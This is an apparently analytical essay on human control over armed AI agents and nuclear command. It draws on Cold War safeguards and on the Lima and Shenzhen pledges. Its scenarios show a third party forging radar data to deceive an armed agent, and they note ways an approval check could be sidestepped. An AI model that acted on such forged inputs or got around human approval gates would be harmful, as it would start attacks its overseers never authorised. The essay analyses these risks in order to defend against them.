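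For strikes on another state, holding is usually the better default, because A can still strike an hour later but cannot take back a strike it has made. The exception is when A's forces would not survive the hour, which is why Schelling's advice to build forces that can survive a surprise attack matters here too. While the request is pending, the agent can still defend A by sounding alarms, moving aircraft out of danger and shooting down incoming missiles.

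The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer the matter to a person "in uncertain scenarios". This is too weak for an armed agent, because C's forgery may leave the agent certain. The agent has to wait until a person approves the strike, however confident it is.

### Bombers, launch crews and coded locks

The US Air Force built the same default into its bombers in the 1950s. It wanted them in the air before Soviet missiles could destroy them on the ground, but it expected its future warning radars to pick up false targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes the solution, which the service called "Fail Safe" (also known as positive control). Crews would take off on warning, fly towards their targets and turn back at a set point unless they received a "go" word, so a radar error alone could not make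 them attack. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, unidentified shapes on the radar could send up crews from any of some 70 bases.

The drawback was that some crews might turn back during a real war. In tests the "go" word reached 95 percent of the aircraft, and jamming or nuclear explosions would probably have lowered that figure. Launching on a false alarm also carried some risk, because Soviet radar crews might have seen armed bombers coming towards them and concluded that they were under attack. The chief of staff was too optimistic when he wrote that such a launch would not carry "the slightest risk".

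Positive control works only for something that can turn around. Intercontinental missiles had no equivalent because nobody could recall one after launch, as Burr (2001) points out in *Launch on Warning*. A drone can circle while it waits for approval, but a missile needs approval before launch.

The two-person rule was one safeguard before the launch of nuclear missiles. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the rule is meant to keep a lone individual from doing anything incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon. The Air Force required both members of the team to know the task's safety requirements and to be able to spot a wrong step promptly.

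Requiring more than one person to launch a missile added little time. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* explains that the two keys in a Minuteman II launch centre were 12 feet apart, so that one person could not turn both, and that the crew of a second launch centre or an airborne command post had to agree. The launch sequence still took less than five minutes.

The rule that two qualified officers stay alert through every shift required a lot of people. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that crews had always slept on duty in breach of the rule. In the 1970s Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. It decided to let one officer nap while the other kept watch, but it had to change the locks to make this safe.

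A launch crew checks whether an order is genuine but cannot check whether the attack that prompted it is real. Similarly, a second approver for an agent's strikes could stop a reckless or disloyal colleague, but would need different evidence from the first approver's to have much chance of stopping a strike prompted by a faked attack.

Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear weapons. President Kennedy worried about the security of American weapons dispersed among NATO allies and, according to the National Security Archive, stopped sending more until plans for the locks were under way. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The locks could stop a deranged individual, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using the weapons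 without authority in a crisis or battle, or make a stolen weapon useless.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from unauthorised use. Making stolen weapons useless would require further work on mechanisms that destroy a weapon if anyone tampers with its lock. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which covered both American and allied forces under NATO, at an estimated cost of about $23 million.

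The locks also meant that a unit could not use its weapons if the code failed to arrive. In a transcript in the National Security Archive, someone speaking with General Lyman Lemnitzer feared "an operational obstruction or delay" if the locks went on weapons aboard American ships. Wiesner replied to such worries that headquarters could, if necessary, release the codes to the American officers who guarded the weapons. That would restore the earlier readiness, but also the danger that the locks were meant to reduce.

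By Blair's account, the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977, and every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Pentagon told Congress it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Blair responded by quoting a 1973 technical manual, which gives eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches. He also quoted Strategic Air Command's 1977 history, which says the command needed to remove the code from the launch centres before one officer could sleep.

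The code's location matters more than the dispute over the zeros, because the code was in the same room as the people it was supposed to restrain. A military would repeat the mistake if it stored a reusable approval where its AI agent could reach it, perhaps to save time in an emergency.

### What counts as cross-border or strategic

The barrier depends on classifying actions correctly. A cross-border action is one with physical or digital effects on another state's territory, forces or systems, and a strategic action is one likely to change whether or how states are at war. Some common military actions are hard to classify.

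The definition rightly covers shooting at a foreign aircraft inside A's own airspace, because the aircraft and its crew belong to B, which may treat their deaths as an attack. A rule based on location would let the agent fire freely there. But a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres every minute, so A cannot wait for an officer to approve each interception. A could let the agent shoot down uncrewed weapons heading for defended places and require approval for anything that might have people on board. If Pakistan had shot down the stray Indian missile in 2022, for example, nobody in India would have been hurt. Since C might make an airliner look like a missile, the agent should treat any aircraft of uncertain identity as crewed, even though this will sometimes let a real missile through.

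Suppose gunmen fire on a police post in A and drive off towards B in a truck, with one of the agent's drones following them. If the permission to attack is tied to the truck, the drone will follow it into B. It is safer to tie the permission to A's territory, so that the drone turns back at the border unless someone approves the crossing. Otherwise C could provoke an incident by using a truck to lure the drone across. If A and B disagree about where the border runs, the agent should treat the disputed strip as foreign, since C would be likely to stage its incident there.

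Jamming any satellite that carries missile warnings or nuclear communications is a strategic action. It would look mild if A graded it by damage and reversibility, because jamming breaks nothing and ends when someone switches off the transmitter. But B's leaders may make an irreversible decision during ten minutes without data from a missile-warning satellite. If A doesn't know what a satellite does, it should treat jamming it as a strategic action too.

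A cyber operation against B might pass through a neutral country. Internet traffic crosses borders constantly, and an officer could not approve every relay. But approval of the target in B does not cover breaking into a neutral country's server to use it as a base, because that changes the neutral country's systems. B might also trace the attack to the server and blame the neutral country, which would serve C's aim. An agent might not choose its route until the operation has begun, so the check has to cover every machine the agent plans to take over, as well as the final target.

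A regional commander who can approve conventional strikes on ordinary runways in B should have to refer a strike to national leaders if the base also holds nuclear forces. A may only want to destroy the runway, but B may think that A is trying to disarm it before a larger attack. For this rule to work, A's target database has to list what else is at each base, and it may be out of date if B moves its nuclear units during a crisis.

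In all these cases, how the other state is likely to see the action matters more than what A intends by it. Where A lacks information, the stricter class is safer. But putting more actions in that class means more requests for each officer, and an officer who receives a hundred in a night is unlikely to study them all.

### A false launch at the border

Suppose an agent watches A's border with B. It receives radar data, camera images and intercepted radio messages, and it controls interceptor missiles and armed drones. C has broken into the network that carries the radar data. One night during a tense week, C inserts false tracks of three rockets rising from a field in B and heading for a garrison town in A, where they would land in about two minutes. C also broadcasts a forged message in which an officer in B orders the launcher's crew to reload.

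The agent plans to sound the sirens, fire interceptors and send a drone to destroy the launcher. If nothing limits its authority, the drone crosses the border and hits the only vehicle in the field, an army truck. Four soldiers die, and to B it looks like an unprovoked attack by A.

Under the limit, the agent still sounds the sirens and launches the interceptors, because these affect nothing that belongs to B. If the rockets are fake, A has wasted some interceptors and frightened a town. The drone can fly to a waiting point on A's side of the border, but it cannot fire into B without the duty officer's approval.

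The request reaches the officer at 02:15. The rockets should have landed by 02:17, so the officer phones the garrison. Nobody there has heard an explosion, because C only made the rockets appear on radar. The officer refuses the strike and asks engineers to examine the radar network. If the officer had not answered, the drone would have stayed where it was.

In 1960, Burr recounts, planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should launch missiles based on a warning system alone. They wanted sensors that would detect actual nuclear explosions. Burr also describes a night when Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call reporting that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was about to phone Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. Someone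 had put a tape for a military exercise into a warning computer.

C could also prepare more thoroughly by having an accomplice set off a bomb in the garrison town at 02:16. The officer hears of the explosion, sees the same radar tracks and forged message as the agent, reads that the agent is 95 percent confident, and approves the strike. The software classified the strike correctly, a named person authorised it, the key covered one launcher and the log is complete, yet A has attacked B on false evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes the same danger when a president with very little time might order "retaliation" after a false alarm.

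To catch this forgery, the officer would need a source that C has not tampered with, such as a satellite run by another service, a patrol within sight of the field or a counterpart in B who answers the hotline. In the earlier illustrative example, a separate source would fail to confirm about 18 of the 180 real attacks, 57 of the 60 forgeries and nearly all of the 10 accidental alarms. If the source does not confirm an attack, the chance that the attack is real falls from 72 percent to about 21 percent.

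Even if the officer is deceived, the narrow approval limits the damage. The agent can attack one launcher and has to ask again before attacking another, so C provokes one strike instead of a whole night of strikes. By morning, A's engineers may have found from the log that only one radar network showed the rockets, and A can tell B what happened. B's leaders may not believe the explanation, because A has just killed four of their soldiers.

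## Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to agreeing on a limit to AI's authority in the case of nuclear weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), meant to stop such weapons spreading, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. By July 2026 all five had publicly accepted that people must keep control of nuclear weapons, especially decisions to use them, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. India and Pakistan had made similar statements.

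No treaty requires human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and governments have worded this rule differently almost every time they have stated it. The differences matter because a third party trying to start a war can exploit whatever the wording leaves out.

### The pledges before Lima

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions about using nuclear weapons. This wording extends the pledge to the analysts who tell a president that missiles are coming and the crews who carry out the order. Each government decides for itself which actions are critical. The retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*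 (2025) that the paper doesn't mention AI.

The three governments had trouble getting others to adopt the wording. The United States put it in a draft of its 2023 declaration on responsible military AI, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Part of the resistance came from states without nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that officials from those states feared the principle might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Paul Dean, a State Department official, also asked China and Russia to match the Western promise, according to Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*.

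In October 2024 President Biden issued the first US national security memorandum on AI. It directed the government to build up its ability to test whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. A companion framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this promise diplomatically, and the framework made it an instruction to American officials.

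A later president can rewrite such an instruction, but the Trump administration has kept the policy. In May 2026 it told the NPT conference that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use.

### One sentence from Lima

Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, both leaders affirmed a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment is easy to agree with, but it is narrow, covering only nuclear weapons and only the decision to use them.

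The leaders affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising an action. "Maintain" implies that both states already have human control, so neither has to change anything. The leaders did not define "human control", and Su and colleagues warn that each country may understand it differently. A government could argue that an officer "on the loop" counts as human control, even if the machine launches unless the officer vetoes it. Neither government has suggested this reading, but the sentence doesn't exclude it.

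The phrase "the decision" narrows the Lima statement further, to one of the five functions that Shanahan lists in American nuclear command: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a leader has decided. An AI system could interpret satellite data as showing an attack, choose the targets and recommend a response. Even if a president then had only ninety seconds to approve that response, a human would still have made the decision.

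The phrase "to use nuclear weapons" does not cover non-nuclear action against another state's nuclear forces, such as bombing a missile base with conventional weapons or blinding a warning radar with a cyber operation. The leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but they did not specify any restrictions.

The White House published the statement in its own summary of the meeting, and China's foreign ministry published a separate account, which Su and colleagues cite for the same principle. Both governments have therefore at least publicly endorsed the idea. But the statement is not a treaty, and the two sides set up no inspections or procedure for complaints. In a briefing published by the White House, a reporter asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that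 it would carry out the agreement. Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not".

Progress since then has been slow. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported that China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, but that the two leaders did not discuss it in depth. CNAS (2026) urged them to move the nuclear question to working-level experts. In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 extends the subject to "major military actions", but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

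### Why China had held back

Two months before Lima, China declined to endorse the document from a Seoul summit on military AI. A reporter asked Sullivan what had changed. He said only Beijing could explain its reasoning.

The Seoul document repeated the 2022 formula about "informing and executing" decisions, whereas the Lima statement mentions only the decision. The difference may mean that China was willing to rule out letting AI decide to launch, but not to limit its use in warning and planning. Su and colleagues describe China as building a layered network of radars and satellites to detect attacks. They also quote a retired colonel of its missile forces who said that China could retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed. Nobody has directly tied AI to that work, but a state that wants to respond within minutes has an obvious reason to keep the option of using it.

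The setting could explain the change just as well, since Xi may have been more willing to make a concession to an American president than to join a text that many states had drafted. Chinese experts have also worried that the United States will use AI to find China's mobile missile launchers, which would threaten China's ability to retaliate. A rule that humans must decide whether to launch does not protect China against this.

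### A statute, a vote and a failed conference

Congress wrote a version of the rule into American law in its defence authorization act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on nuclear use. A president cannot cancel a statute as easily as a memorandum, but this one states a policy, and "should not compromise" leaves officials plenty of room for interpretation. A 2023 bill that Congress did not pass would have gone further by barring federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

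The UN General Assembly addressed the question on 1 December 2025 in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", which would include a false picture created by a third party.

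The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. France and Britain voted against the resolution although it took favourable note of their own pledge. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

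*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises their reasons. The three Western powers objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought that the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. These reasons had little to do with wanting machines to launch nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the states also wanted to prevent a non-binding text from creating expectations about how they should behave. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026 but did not oblige any state to change its systems.

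The table compares three of the texts by the steps that could lead to a nuclear war.

| Step | 2022 commitment | Lima statement | 2025 UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | Covered if critical to the decision | Not covered | Covered |
| Advising leaders and planning targets | Covered if critical to the decision | Not covered | Covered |
| Deciding to launch | Covered | Covered | Covered |
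| Carrying out the order | Covered if critical to the decision | Unclear | Covered |
| Striking another state's nuclear forces with conventional weapons | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Attacking another state's nuclear command by cyber means | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The first four rows concern how a state handles its own nuclear weapons, and the broader texts cover these fairly well. None of the texts covers the last two rows, which concern what a state does to another state's nuclear weapons.

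The 2026 NPT review conference could have given the rule wider backing. It ended in May without a consensus document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February. The American, Russian and French national reports to the conference each addressed human control, but a national report commits only the government that wrote it.

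### Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea

Russia accepts human control in principle but resists almost every attempt to define it. In December 2024 it told the UN that human control was an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but it opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the law does not clearly define them. The same month, the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology was not yet well enough understood, an objection that will weaken if the technology improves.

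Russia was firmer in its report to the 2026 conference. It promised that human involvement and judgement would play "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership. This wording matters because Russia inherited Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders.

India's position has changed the most. In October 2025, Su and colleagues listed it among the states without a clear official position. In February 2026, its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This could be broader than the Lima statement, since decisions to move warheads or raise the alert level are also decisions regarding nuclear weapons.

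Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged all nuclear states to endorse it. It abstained on the UN resolution partly because it thought the text too narrow, arguing that AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems. Its experience in May 2025 gives some support to this argument. A missile that India fired as part of a conventional campaign struck an airbase close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres, and Pakistan had less than a minute to judge whether the warhead was nuclear.

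North Korea has taken no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, and it voted against the resolution. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces allows pre-emptive use and provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may only mean that officers, not a machine, would launch the strike under a plan made in advance. Even so, the law is the clearest published example of a nuclear state preparing to act without a new decision from its leader. The Lima statement does not apply to North Korea.

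### How much the rule changes

Critics say that in the Lima agreement Biden and Xi gave up something neither of them wanted. Sullivan nearly conceded this when he told reporters that he wasn't saying anybody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal decision procedures. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford 2026) describes the agreement as addressing the "killer robots" question, the one most people think of first.

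A rule against an unlikely danger could do some harm if governments treated the problem as solved. The policy researchers Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan made this point in War on the Rocks within weeks of the Lima meeting. They wrote that avoiding a "Skynet" scenario, in which AI seizes control of nuclear weapons, does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch. AI could contribute to such a launch by misreading radar data or skewing a president's options, even if humans stayed in charge throughout.

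Sullivan's defence was that "you need to start somewhere". He was thinking of the longer term, when two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about it. A promise is easiest to make before anyone wants to break it, and the incentive to break this one could grow. Su and colleagues warn that nuclear states may change their positions as they seek to respond at machine speed. A state that had publicly promised to keep a human in charge would then have to justify the change to its rivals, and perhaps to its own generals.

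Some evidence suggests that other governments have followed. The UN resolution cited the Lima statement and urged "other similar explicit declarations", and India made such a declaration two months later. A 2026 interview in War on the Rocks describes the period since December 2024 as one of "modest progress". This doesn't prove that the Lima statement led to the later ones, since India could have reached the same view alone. But the critics' argument is strongest against the claim that the rule made the world much safer in 2024. The rule's defenders never really claimed that, and whether it was worth having depends on what governments add to it.

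### Proposals to give the rule content

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 begin by objecting that the principle of human control is not enough. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls it necessary but insufficient in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), because states have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold each other to account. The association's journal, Arms Control Today, followed in November with an article on turning the principle into operational safeguards.

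As a starting point, Saltini and Pan proposed in 2024 that states assess the risk of an AI system before connecting it to nuclear command, and build in safeguards and backups. States would then judge the whole arrangement by how likely it is to cause a wrongful launch, rather than by whether a human is present. That risk might still be too high if the human approves whatever the AI recommends.

Shanahan would also examine the systems that inform the decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many more sensors and networks feed information into them. An error in a conventional intelligence tool could pass from one report to the next until it reached a president who didn't know AI was involved. He wants governments to trace these paths, have teams attack the systems to find weaknesses, and require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments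 that support nuclear options. If militaries use AI agents near nuclear command at all, he wants humans to set clear limits on them.

Disclosing the use of AI would take little effort and would help against a third party. An adviser who knows that a language model summarised the intercepts can ask for the originals. But an "AI-assisted" label loses its value once it appears on every report, which may happen soon.

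SIPRI's researchers suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. It would cover any autonomous platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, so that states can't evade the ban by labelling a nuclear platform as conventional. The researchers think no such weapon is in operation yet, which should make a ban easier to accept. They also propose rules for behaviour, modelled on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, one from 1972 on preventing incidents between their forces at sea and one from 1989 on preventing dangerous military activities more generally. An equivalent for AI might set out how autonomous vessels should behave near another state's nuclear submarines. A rival could check compliance by observing a vessel's course, which is much easier than inspecting its software.

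Kimball asks the major nuclear states for a formal, ideally binding commitment and for technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Like the check on an agent's strike requests, a firebreak could block any plan to strike a listed nuclear site until a person approves it. Kimball also wants states to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This would give leaders time to check a warning, which would help human control more than any definition could.

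Verification is the hardest part of the agreement. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal that Trump and Xi extend it to other nuclear powers and have their governments work out how to verify it. Nobody has shown how to verify it without exposing nuclear states' closely guarded secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no means of checking human control over each other's weapons. An inspector could watch an officer turn a key during a visit without learning how the system would behave in a war.

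Perry World House is more hopeful. In November 2026 it described a new project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. It argues that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not be out of date within months. Private companies built much of the technology, and their standards and testing methods are already partly public, so governments could cite them in an agreement without revealing classified programmes. Shared tests would show that both sides had a reasonable standard, but not that either was applying it to its nuclear forces.

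### A conventional attack under the nuclear rule

Suppose A and B have both accepted the Lima wording and intend to follow it. C's forgery leads A's agent to destroy one of B's missile-warning radars with a conventional missile, and B's president, fearing a disarming attack, orders a nuclear launch. A human made the only decision to use nuclear weapons, so both states complied with the rule.

Su and colleagues note that Ukrainian drones with AI guidance hit Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such strikes don't inevitably lead to nuclear war. But Russia knew who was attacking and why, and it was already at war with a country that had no nuclear weapons. A sudden strike by a nuclear-armed rival would look much more like the start of a disarming attack.

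The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", and Russia's 2024 doctrine treats harm to critically important state or military infrastructure as a factor in deciding on nuclear use. A dialogue between Chinese and American experts identified cyber operations by third parties seeking to provoke a conflict as a danger to nuclear stability. In September 2026 another group of experts from the two countries warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

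The nuclear rule therefore completely blocks the route in which C deceives a machine that has authority to launch. If no state has such a machine today, the rule removes almost none of today's risk, and its value is in preventing states from building one later. On the conventional route, the rule does not change the likelihood of A's first strike. It does require a person to decide on any nuclear reply, which could stop a provoked war from becoming a nuclear one. But by then A has already attacked B, and the catalytic war may have begun.

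## Rules for conventional strikes and cyber operations

A missile strike on a radar station needs much less authority than a nuclear launch, and a cyber operation against the same radar may need less still. States had rules about who may use force across a border, and on what grounds, long before AI agents existed. Most of the newer rules written for AI cover how a weapon selects its targets. Few cover whether A attacks B at all, which is the decision that matters most to a third party like C.

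### Who may order an attack on another state

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter does not specify who within a state must decide to use force, so nothing in it prevents a government from leaving that decision to a machine.

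National orders fill that gap. American forces work under standing rules of engagement, which tell commanders when they may fire. The unclassified part of the 2005 version gives every unit commander the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. Attacks on another country, however, are ordered by the president through the defence secretary. Congress has the constitutional power to declare war, though presidents have often struck without asking. Once a senior enough authority declares a foreign force hostile, American units may attack it even if it has not threatened them.

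American forces in the Persian Gulf used both kinds of authority in 1988. In April a mine nearly sank the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*. President Reagan and his advisers chose the response, and four days after the explosion American forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms, which grew into a naval battle. In July the captain of the cruiser *Vincennes*, who did not need Washington's approval to fire, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter closing on his ship and shot it down, killing 290 people.

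Iran took the platform attacks to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2003 that the United States had not proved that Iran laid the mine. Other mines in the area carried Iranian serial numbers, which the court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and Iraq, then at war with Iran, was also laying mines. The court therefore rejected the American claim of self-defence, but it also rejected Iran's demand for compensation, on other grounds.

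If A bombed B because of C's forgery, A's legal position would be worse than that of the United States, because B would be innocent. The court treated the need for self-defence as an objective question, so A's honest belief probably would not excuse the attack. A also could not easily blame its agent, because states are responsible for what their forces do, even when those forces exceed their orders. This liability gives A a good reason to be careful in advance, but it would do little for B during the crisis, since the court ruled fifteen years after the battle.

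The right of unit self-defence is the dangerous part of these rules for a designer to copy. A ship's captain judges hostile intent from training, the political situation and a sense of what would be odd. A designer who writes the same permission into an agent turns it into a threshold, and C can study how to cross it. The permission can also reach further than it seems to. The American rules let a unit pursue attackers who remain a threat, and an agent that reasons from "defend this base" to "destroy whatever is guiding the missiles" has gone from defending a unit to attacking a country without anyone deciding that it should.

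### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It applies to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

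The Pentagon requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, and it left "appropriate" undefined on purpose so that the level could vary with the weapon and the situation. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government explained that the phrase called for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A human therefore doesn't have to approve each shot, though many people read the phrase that way. An officer who sends an armed drone to patrol a certain area for two hours, with orders to destroy any rocket launcher there, has exercised the required judgment, and the drone may then pick the launcher itself.

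The directive mainly requires a review. Before the armed forces develop an autonomous weapon, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it, and a similar group must approve it again before anyone fields it. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, that it will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot, and that it is protected against tampering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

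The most important exception to the review is for systems that defend a base or a ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time, provided that a person supervises the systems and they fire at objects rather than people. One example is a ship's gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles. The exception is sensible, and it matches the earlier distinction between intercepting a rocket and destroying the launcher that supposedly fired it. It would not cover a drone that crosses the border to hit the launcher.

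A drone of that sort would have to go through review, but the reviewers could approve it. The directive sets no special condition for attacks on a state with which the United States is at peace, and it doesn't require a person to confirm the source of an attack before the weapon responds. It is meant mainly to prevent weapons from malfunctioning, hitting civilians or falling under an enemy's control. C's false radar tracks cause none of these failures, because the drone works as designed, hits a military vehicle and stays under A's command.

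The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cited it by date. A defence secretary can replace it by signing a new one, but the defence authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change. The fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, and the fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers. These provisions keep Congress informed but don't restrict what the Pentagon may do. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons unless a human authorises it. A defence secretary could not cancel that restriction if the bill became law.

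### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding is the first step that Washington and Beijing have taken together beyond nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November 2026 during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The public learned of the understanding the next day, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described it in an interview with the business channel CNBC. He referred to AI as "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for it.

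In the interview, which Reuters reported and AsiaOne carried as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He said that under the agreement humans should "always be involved" whenever SI makes a military decision, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

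These are different rules. The first covers every military decision, down to the choice of a single target, and would be stricter than Directive 3000.09. Read literally, it also lets the AI make the decision as long as a human takes some part. The other two cover only "major" actions or operations, and the last covers only the launch. A general who approved an operation would satisfy the last rule even if an agent later added targets in another country. Bessent was speaking in an interview, so his wording shouldn't be treated as carefully drafted legal text, but it is the only wording available to interpret.

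China's official account is much vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military AI or any agreement or joint text on it. Bessent, by contrast, listed the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

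Xi had used nearly the same words two months before, during his state visit to Washington in September. He told Trump that the world's two largest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). This too was Xi's own statement rather than joint wording. The phrase about human control therefore has a clear Chinese history, while the limit on "major military actions" comes from the American side.

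Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did release a separate short statement in Shenzhen, after a meeting covered in Global News' *Trump, Xi and Putin reach agreements on oil and nuclear risks* (2026). For the military AI agreement, though, readers have two accounts, Bessent's interview and Xinhua's report, and they do not match. The Lima statement is not a treaty, but it is better documented because the two governments published compatible versions.

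Whether the understanding would help prevent catalytic war depends on what "major" means. If it means large, then a single drone strike that kills four soldiers at a border is minor, as is jamming a warning satellite for ten minutes, which kills nobody. An agent could do either on its own. C needs only one such act, and would choose it because it counted as minor. If "major" instead means likely to start or widen a war, both acts are covered, but before the agent acts, each government has to guess how the other would react.

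"Involved" is equally vague. It could describe an officer who studies the evidence and approves one strike, an officer who watches a screen with thirty seconds to object, or a commander who switched the system on last month. Only the first arrangement makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it strikes, as a limit on its authority is meant to do.

The understanding still has value because it is the only US–China commitment aimed at conventional strikes, which the nuclear rule does not cover. The two governments could fix much of what is wrong with it by listing which strikes count as major instead of defining the term. They could agree, for example, that strikes on each other's territory, warning systems, satellites and command networks count as major whatever their size. A list would leave less to argue about during a crisis, and neither side would have to reveal how its software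 works.

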